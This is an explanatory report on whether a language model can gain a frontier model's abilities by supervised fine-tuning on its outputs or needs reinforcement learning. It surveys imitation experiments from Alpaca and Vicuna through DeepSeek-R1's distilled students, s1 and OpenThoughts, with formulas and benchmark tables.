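# Can a model gain a frontier model's abilities by training on its outputs, or does it need reinforcement learning?

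## What is the difference between copying a model's answers and learning from a grader?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text and can then improve it in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a program that compares an answer with an answer key, a set of software tests, or another model.

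SFT examples can come from a strong model instead of people. A developer sends it questions, saves its answers and fine-tunes a weaker model on them. This is imitation, with the strong model as teacher and the weaker one as student. Imitation needs only the teacher's text, and the companies behind the most capable models, known as frontier models, sell access to that text. RL needs no teacher, but it does need problems to practise on, a reliable grader and enough computing power to generate many attempts. If imitation transfers most of a frontier model's ability, a laboratory cannot sell access without giving away much of what it built. Otherwise, a rival who buys the text still has most of the work to do.

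### The base model

Both methods start from a model that has already learned to predict text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called its vocabulary. It computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. To write, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, the model computes these probabilities at each position in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable.

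*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the process for a current family of open models. The largest, with about 375 billion weights, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. A model at this stage, called a base model, has most of its knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany.

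The K2 Team then applied RL in five areas of work, merged the resulting models into one, and finished with a round of SFT. Developers routinely use both methods, though most of what follows treats them as alternatives. Base models also learn from other models' writing. About 10 trillion tokens in the K2 pre-training data are synthetic, meaning AI systems generated them at least in part.

### Supervised fine-tuning

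SFT continues the same next-token training on a smaller and more selective set of texts. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Write $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier part of the response. The loss, which training makes as small as it can, is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the example's tokens:

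$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Developers average this over all the examples. They usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

Suppose the teacher's response has three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the tokens add 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30 to the loss, for a total of 3.22. Most of the loss comes from the third token, which the student would seldom have written, and that token also has the strongest effect on the student's training update. If training raises that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss falls to 1.83.

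The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is correct. Training pushes the student toward a wrong answer in the examples as strongly as toward a right one, and it gives no credit to a student that would have reached the right answer by another route.

### Reinforcement learning

RL replaces the fixed example with the model's own attempt. Its objective is the expected score of those attempts:

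$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of problems and $R(x,y)$ is the score the grader gives to response $y$. The notation $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means the response comes from the model being trained. Nobody can compute this average over every possible response, so developers estimate it from a sample.

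There is an obstacle. A grader that outputs 1 for right and 0 for wrong gives no indication of how to change the weights. The probability of each attempt, however, varies smoothly with the weights, and a short piece of calculus turns this into a usable rule:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

To learn from a grader, a model samples some attempts, and training raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. Nathan Lambert derives this rule in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and explains a standard refinement, subtracting a baseline such as the average score from each score. This leaves the expected update unchanged and makes individual updates much less noisy.

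*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a version of this called group relative policy optimization. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the baseline is their average score. An attempt with score $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Take the problem 17 × 24, whose answer is 408, and suppose the model splits it into 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4 and makes four attempts, of which one is right.

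| Attempt | Working | Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 + 68 | 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 340 + 58 | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 340 + 78 | 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 320 + 68 | 388 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The right attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training makes every token in attempt 1 more likely and every token in the other three less likely, including the tokens in their correct steps.

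Comparing the attempts still partly separates correct steps from errors, even though the grader checked only the final answers. The correct step "340" occurs in attempts 1, 2 and 3, and its advantages add up to about +0.58. The correct step "68" occurs in attempts 1 and 4, for a total of about +1.15. Each of the three errors ends up at −0.58. These sums are rough because the same step has a slightly different effect after different earlier text. Separating steps this way takes many more attempts when a solution is thousands of tokens long.

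When all four attempts are right, or all four wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Larger groups make this less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on a later model, describes training with 16 attempts per question, using rules to check final answers in mathematics and test cases to check code. The full method also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

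SFT and RL both update a model using a weighted sum of the gradients of token log-probabilities, and *DeepSeekMath* writes the two as a single formula. In SFT, the tokens come from a fixed dataset and every weight is 1. In group-relative RL, the model generates the tokens itself, and the weights are the advantages, which can be negative. SFT on good examples has no negative weights. It raises the probability of what the teacher wrote, and other continuations become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one.

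### Two meanings of distillation

Many people in the field use "distillation" for what this report calls imitation, but the word originally had a narrower meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to match all the probabilities that a large network produced, including those of wrong answers. In their example, an image classifier that sees a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the probability of "carrot". The ratio contains information about how the large network groups things, which the label "BMW" alone does not.

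A language model produces such a list at every token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. In distillation proper, the student is trained to match the whole list. Hinton and colleagues also flatten the list with a "temperature" so that the small entries count for more in training. At a temperature of 2, these three become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. In imitation, the student is trained only on the word "Canberra".

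Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out both versions for translation models. Their word-level loss compares the two models' full lists at each position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k} q(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$ and the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Their sequence-level version has the teacher write out one translation and trains the student on it as if it were ordinary data. Replace $q$ by a list with 1 on the token the teacher wrote and 0 everywhere else, and the formula above becomes the SFT loss.

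A teacher's full probability lists contain far more data than its sampled text. The larger K2 models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so full lists for a 1,000-token response would hold about 250 million probabilities, while the text holds 1,000 tokens. Training on either should still lead toward the same result. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities. Someone who put the Australian question to the teacher a thousand times would see "Sydney" about eighty times. But nobody can do that for every position of a long response, because two samples soon diverge and the same preceding text hardly ever recurs.

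Distillation in the original sense isn't possible through an interface that returns only text. Some interfaces also return a few probabilities, but a user post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another post, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Lambert notes in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training that matching token by token also requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, and models from different companies usually don't. Outsiders to a closed model are therefore left with SFT on its text.

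### Reasoning traces

How much that text contains depends on the teacher. Recent models write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* instructs the model to put the working between one pair of markers and the answer between another, so that software can separate them. For 17 × 24, the answer alone is "408", while the trace adds the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. On a hard problem, the trace may run to tens of thousands of tokens and include false starts and corrections.

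SFT applies the same loss to reasoning traces and answers, so a student given both is trained to reproduce the method as well as the result. Companies with closed models usually hide the trace or show a summary, so an outsider's dataset may contain answers without the reasoning that produced them.

### One attempt or many

Claims about what a student has gained depend on how one counts success. The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right. Its companion is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it: draw $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

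$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 10 attempts, the estimate is 0.2 for pass@1 and 1 − 56/252, or 0.78, for pass@5. A benchmark score is the average of these estimates over its problems.

Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@10. If one model solves every problem on a test half the time, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. With ten attempts at each problem, the first reaches 99.9 percent and the second stays at 50. Training that made the first model right every time would double its pass@1 but barely change its pass@10. Much of the argument about RL is over whether such training gives a model a new ability or makes it more reliable at one it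 already had.

Pass@k also shows when RL can begin to work, because it is the chance that a group of $k$ attempts contains at least one success. Chen and colleagues give an example of a programming problem that their model solved with probability 0.005 per attempt. At that rate, about 8 percent of groups of 16 contain a success, and the other 92 percent produce no update. Many developers therefore begin with a cold start, a first round of SFT that raises the success rate enough to give RL successes to reinforce.

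### Whose text, and how much feedback

In RL, the model being trained is called the "policy". Training is on-policy when it uses text the student has just produced, and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere. Group-relative RL is on-policy, while imitation is off-policy because the teacher wrote the text.

Imitation gives dense feedback. A 1,000-token response supplies 1,000 targets, one at every step. But each target answers the question of what comes next after the teacher's words. A teacher that never writes 17 × 4 = 58 never shows how to notice and repair that slip, and a student prone to it will meet the situation for the first time in use. RL has the opposite profile. The attempts contain whatever mistakes the student currently makes, so training bears directly on them, but a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Thinking Machines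 compares the two to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner gets into, and learning by playing without a coach, where the only news is who won. (A hybrid, on-policy distillation, has the teacher score each token of the student's own text.)

The SFT loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so with unlimited text and a large enough student, imitation would reproduce the teacher entirely, however the teacher gained its skills. Actual students are often smaller than their teachers, see a limited amount of text, and may never see the teacher's reasoning traces. RL doesn't limit the student to a teacher's ability, but each update can only strengthen something the student has already managed to write. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which abilities a student can learn from a teacher's text and which it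 has to practise for itself.

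## Why did the first attempts to copy ChatGPT disappoint?

Developers first tried imitation on a large scale in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their work is dated, because both the student models and the teacher were far weaker than today's models. It led to a well-known verdict against imitation, but later experiments have upheld only part of that verdict.

### The hope of early 2023

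In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Someone leaked the weights within about a week, which gave outsiders a capable base model to experiment on, though one with no training in conversation. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) added some for less than $600. The Stanford group started with 175 human-written instructions and responses, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a close relative of ChatGPT, to generate 52,000 more, and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the generated examples for three hours. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written each, and preferred the fine-tuned LLaMA's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

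LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed two weeks later. A group of university researchers collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, so they didn't have to pay for ChatGPT's answers. They trained the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on these conversations for about $300, then had GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, score Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions. Vicuna's total was 638, which was 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693, and the announcement's title advertised "90%* ChatGPT Quality". A note for the asterisk described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". The scale was also generous, because in a separate comparison with Vicuna, GPT-4 gave the untuned LLaMA 513 points, or 74 percent of ChatGPT's total, even though it often failed to follow instructions at all.

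Many people took the results at face value. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, warning that offering wide access to a model lets competitors "nearly-clone" it. A Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau, argued in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage, and that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo in May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it.

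The people who built the student models were more careful. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca made up facts more often than its teacher seemed to, and that it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. LMSYS acknowledged that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics. *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) described a similar model, built at Berkeley, that crowd workers rated at least equal to ChatGPT in more than half of their comparisons. The Berkeley group also noticed that the model stated falsehoods with great confidence, and suspected that small models learn a teacher's confident style before its accuracy. Most of the group tested this within two months.

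### More data or a better base model

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained several models to imitate ChatGPT. They started from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and from the LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots in online chat channels. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, so they could separate the effect of more data from the effect of a better base model.

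About 70 crowd workers compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated roughly 70 percent of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Ratings kept improving with larger base models but soon stopped improving with more training data.

The researchers also ran tests with fixed answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, Natural Questions asks for short facts from Wikipedia, and HumanEval is the set of programming problems that Chen and colleagues introduced along with pass@k. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, a revised version of the paper, added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On all four, students trained on the broad dataset did no better than the LLaMA they started from. As the amount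 of data grew, scores stayed flat or fell. As the base model grew, they rose on every test. (The smallest base model came from an older family, so that comparison mixes size with better pre-training. The authors used size only as a stand-in for quality.)

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" explained the disappointing results by arguing that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to bring that knowledge out. LLaMA-13B had trained on a trillion tokens, about 6,700 times as many as the largest imitation dataset contained. LIMA, a study from the same month, made the related claim that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches format.

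John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has warned that training a student model to imitate a better-informed teacher can teach it to make up answers. Suppose a training example asks who played a minor character in a television series, and the teacher gives the actor's name. A student that doesn't know this fact can reduce its loss by memorising the name, or by learning to give a plausible name whenever it gets this kind of question. The latter habit carries over to questions outside the training data.

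### Why the raters were misled

The students learned ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. Gudibande and colleagues compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's, and compared pairs of ChatGPT answers to find the highest agreement one could expect. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the untuned LLaMA's answer did too 13 percent of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, the figure was 81 percent, against 83 percent for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57 percent of the untuned LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone, and 99 percent after training on only 20 million tokens. In one example, a student's comparison of two reinforcement learning algorithms was completely wrong, even though it followed ChatGPT's format of an overview, a list of differences and a summary.

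A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can see an answer's tone and layout, but has to do research to find its errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone by telling several models to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowd workers missed more errors in the assertive answers. They reported more errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, though the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers sound more assertive.

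Using a model as the judge did not solve the problem. GPT-4 rated the imitators somewhat lower than the crowd workers did, but its ratings followed the same trends. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on a dozen datasets and found that GPT-4 tended to prefer the models that gave longer, more varied answers. Its preferences had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a model's answers.

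The choice of prompts also made the imitation models look better. Gudibande and colleagues had removed coding requests from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge the answers reliably, and coding was one of the imitation models' weakest areas. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) soon reported scores for both conversation and knowledge. On conversational questions that GPT-4 marked out of ten, LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, 7.94. On MMLU, a knowledge test, they scored 47.0, 52.1 and 70.0. Imitation had closed 71 percent of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 in conversation, but only 22 percent in knowledge.

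Style still affects how people rate much stronger models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. When *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* adjusted the rankings for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models. Length had the largest effect.

### One task or all of them

The same base models learned much more when the data covered a single task. For factual questions, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. For summarising, they collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages and then tested the trained models on news articles. They scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference summary.

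| Model | Imitation data | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | one task | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | one task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

When trained on data for a single task, the larger student closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT on factual questions, and half of the gap in summarising. Training on the broad data made it worse at factual questions and improved its summarising about half as much as the single-task data did.

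It is less clear what the students had learned. Six thousand questions cover very little of Wikipedia, so they can't have supplied most of the answers on the test. More probably, LLaMA already held many of these facts, and the examples trained it to state them in two or three words. Natural Questions accepts only exact matches, so a chatty answer can fail even when it is right. The paper also suggests that conversational training clashed with the form of some tests. These scores therefore probably understate what the broad students knew, and narrow imitation may have succeeded as much because of format as because of knowledge. The difference would matter little to a company that only needs a cheap summariser.

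### How the verdict has held up

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues concluded that "model imitation is a false promise" and that open developers should work on better base models instead. The milder 2024 version described imitation as useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic text, but still concluded that more imitation data alone would not close the gap in ability.

The finding that the base model is important has held up well, and Wang and colleagues provided cleaner evidence for it than the original study. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight versions of LLaMA and its successor, LLaMA-2, on the same mixture of human and GPT-written examples. LLaMA-2 had trained on twice as many tokens before fine-tuning. On school mathematics, fine-tuning raised LLaMA's score from 10 to 25 percent and LLaMA-2's from 12 to 37 percent. One would expect LLaMA-2's larger gain if fine-tuning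 draws on abilities that a model already has from pre-training.

The claim that broad imitation adds no ability was too strong. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT conversations alone, it improved on several of the tests where the Berkeley students had not:

| Test | LLaMA-13B | After ShareGPT | ChatGPT | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 | 20% |
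| Knowledge (MMLU) | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 27% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 39.3 | 40.4 | 66.1 | 4% |
| Programming (HumanEval, pass@10) | 28.6 | 34.1 | 88.4 | 9% |

Part of the gain on MMLU may again come from format, because Wang and colleagues gave the models no sample questions while the Berkeley group gave five. That difference can't explain the gain in mathematics, where both groups supplied worked examples. The groups also used different versions of the ShareGPT data, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even on the more favourable figures, most of the gap remained, and accuracy on questions in other languages fell from 43.2 to 30.5.

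Using larger student models made little difference. After training on ShareGPT, the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, improved from 50 to 59 percent in school mathematics, still well below ChatGPT's 76, and its score in mixed reasoning fell slightly. So the small size of the original student models was not the main reason for the disappointing results, at least with chat data of this kind.

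The content of the data mattered more. Most ChatGPT conversations that people post are not about mathematics, and ChatGPT's answers in 2023 contained short explanations at best. Wang and colleagues also trained LLaMA-13B on 100,000 problems with human-written, step-by-step solutions. Its score in school mathematics rose from 14.5 to 40.0, twice the gain from ShareGPT, even though the solutions averaged only 53 tokens. They attributed such differences to how well each dataset represented the skill being tested, and argued that imitation could achieve a good deal if its data covered a wide enough range of skills.

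Gudibande and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. They wrote that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a far more varied dataset, closer in size to those used for pre-training, and doubted that anyone could or should collect one. Developers now routinely generate text in such quantities. The K2 Team's synthetic pre-training data is more than 60,000 times the size of the largest dataset in the 2023 study, though much of it may not come from a stronger model. Gudibande and colleagues also noted that they had used only SFT, and that a developer might get further by having the teacher guide reinforcement learning. Their results can't settle whether a student needs RL, because they compared imitation only with better pre-training and not with training on graded attempts.

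"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" predicted that imitation would work well between groups with equally good base models, and that a company whose advantage lay in its fine-tuning data would be easier to copy than one with a better base model. That prediction has held up better than the paper's main conclusion. Over the next two years, open base models improved greatly, and developers began to train reasoning into their models after pre-training, where an imitator could hope to copy it. In 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned open models on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces, and the models made large gains in mathematics and programming without any RL of their own.

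## What changed when students could copy the teacher's reasoning?

DeepSeek released R1 and its six students in January 2025, and the students remain the clearest demonstration that imitation can transfer a difficult skill. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 804,745 examples. About 600,000 of these contained reasoning, mostly on mathematics and programming. To produce the reasoning examples, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each problem several times, then kept only the correct attempts that were readable and didn't mix languages. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing and translation.

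The dataset averaged 5,355 tokens per example and totaled about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times the size of the largest dataset in the 2023 Berkeley study. DeepSeek expected RL to improve the students further, but left it out to show what imitation could do alone.

The scores below, from *DeepSeek-R1*, cover three tests. AIME is an exam for strong American school students, with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7 percent.

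| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B weights | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| R1 after its first round of RL | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 |
| R1, finished | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
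| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

Alibaba's own chat version of the same model gives a rough idea of where the 32B student started. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists its scores on the three tests as 26.7, 84.0 and 49.0. On that basis, imitation closed 86 percent of the gap to R1 on AIME, 77 percent on MATH-500 and 58 percent on GPQA Diamond. In the 2023 experiment with ShareGPT conversations, imitation closed at most 27 percent of the gap on any test.

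These figures slightly understate what the student learned, because its reasoning examples came from the intermediate version of R1. The student was within 1.4 points of that model on AIME and had almost the same rating in programming contests (1691 against 1687). It was 6 points behind on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, and almost 9 behind on GPQA Diamond. Science questions depend more on stored facts, and R1 has 671 billion weights to store them in. The contrast between mathematics and science was sharper in the smallest student, which easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but scored not far above the 25 percent that guessing would give on GPQA.

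### Reinforcement learning on a model of the same size

DeepSeek also checked whether the 32B model could have done as well without a teacher. It trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems.

| 32B Qwen model after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
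| Imitation of R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Imitation outperformed RL on every test. DeepSeek concluded that learning from a stronger model is cheaper and more effective for small models, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

This result shows that a developer with a mid-sized model and access to a strong teacher's traces had little reason in early 2025 to begin with RL. It doesn't prove that imitation beats RL in general, though people often cite it as proof. R1's own reasoning ability came largely from RL on a much bigger base model, so DeepSeek was comparing RL on a smaller model with imitation of what RL had already found on a larger one. The two runs also used different training data and different amounts of computing power.

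The advantage of copying a teacher's reasoning over RL was even greater for small models. When DeepSeek tried RL early on with a 7B model and a 16B model, neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. A separate RL run on a 7B mathematics model reached 22.3 percent. A 7B model trained on R1's outputs scored 55.5 percent, although it had the advantage of a newer base model.

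### Answers without the reasoning

R1's mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens, far longer than ChatGPT's explanations in 2023. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the reasoning. They used R1's 7B student as the teacher and fine-tuned three small models on its full responses to two sets of mathematics problems, then repeated the training with only the final answers.

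| Student | GSM8K, with traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, with traces | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 10.4 |

On school mathematics (GSM8K), the Qwen student scored 74.9 percent after training with traces and 6.1 percent after training on answers alone. The 69-point difference probably overstates how much the student learned from the traces. A model trained only on answers learns to answer at once, so it may stop writing out working that it could already do. Some of the difference may therefore be damage from answer-only training, but Ma and colleagues don't list the students' scores before training, which would show how much. On the harder MATH problems, the smallest Llama gained almost nothing from the traces.

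An answer alone teaches a student model little because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it use that result in later steps. A student trained on the teacher's reasoning for 17 × 24 learns to write 340, then 68, and then their sum, and each step is easy given the text before it. A student trained only on "408" has to complete the whole calculation before it writes the first digit. That may be possible for a small multiplication, but not for a problem with thirty dependent steps.

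The answer also doesn't show the student which method to use. A student can lower its loss on "408" by learning to multiply, by memorising this one product, or by learning a shortcut that works on the training set. An AIME answer is one of a thousand numbers, so it carries at most about 10 bits, and nothing in it favours the general method over the shortcut. A trace shows the method, but this helps only if the steps are in a form the student can use. When Ma and colleagues had another model rewrite the traces in obscure technical language, as a defence against copying, the Qwen student's score fell to 13.6 percent even though the traces still included the final answers.

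Answers are far more useful in RL, where the model produces its own reasoning and the answer is needed only to check the result. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by RL on a base model with no reasoning examples, scoring only the correctness and format of its responses. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. A rival that can buy only a closed model's answers could in principle use them the same way, to grade its own model's responses.

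### A thousand examples or a million

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to find out how few traces would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then removed badly formatted examples and every question that a 7B or 32B Qwen model could already solve. They drew 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions, across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 afterwards, while the teacher solved 18.

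The researchers got the model to solve two more problems by intervening while it ran. Whenever it started to end its reasoning, their software blocked the ending and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work and correct a mistake.

Their paper also lists other 32B Qwen models that learned from traces, which gives a rough picture of what more data adds:

| Training examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 |
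|---|---|---|
| none | – | 26.7 |
| 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0 |
| 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 |
| 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 |
| 800,000 | R1 | 72.6 |

The first thousand examples produced half of the total gain, but they had to be well chosen. A random thousand from the same pool gave a score of 36.7. All 59,000 gave 53.3, only one problem more than the selected thousand. A 30-problem test is too small to establish that the full set is better, and the reported confidence interval runs from 13 points worse than the selected thousand to 20 points better.

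Smaller students needed far more data. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7B Qwen model trained on the same 17,000 R1 traces that took the 32B model to 63.3 scored 14.3 on AIME, about the same as before training. With 114,000 examples it reached 29.3, with a million 60.7, and with 1.2 million 69.0. The recipe also improved as the dataset grew, so quantity doesn't explain the whole rise. But average scores also rose when the researchers held each recipe fixed and increased the data from 316 examples to 31,600.

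Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes a good dataset. Most used 31,600 examples and the same 7B student. The choice of questions mattered a great deal. Students trained on the best source of programming questions averaged 27.5 on programming tests, while those trained on the worst averaged 7.0. Using one or two good sources worked better than using sixteen. Harder questions helped, as did questions that drew long responses from another model. Asking the teacher for 16 different solutions to each question worked about as well as finding new questions, which makes a large dataset much easier to build.

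Neither group found that the traces had to be correct. A grader judged only 53.6 percent of the solutions correct in the thousand examples Muennighoff and colleagues selected. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of removing wrong answers, and none worked better than keeping them all. A long attempt that reaches a wrong answer still contains many valid steps, and strict filtering tends to discard the hardest questions. The student seems to learn mostly from how the teacher works through a problem.

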